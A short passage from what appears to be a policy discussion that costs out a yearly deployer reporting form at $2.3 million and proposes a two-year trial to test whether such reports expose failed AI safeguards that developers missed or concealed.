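If 46,000 firms each spent an hour a year on the form, at $50 an hour, it would cost $2.3 million a year, a little more than two AAL-2 audits. A government could try it for two years and count how often a deployer's report led the institute to a failed safeguard that the developer had missed or kept quiet about. If that never happened, the government should stop collecting the reports and let the two regimes run separately.
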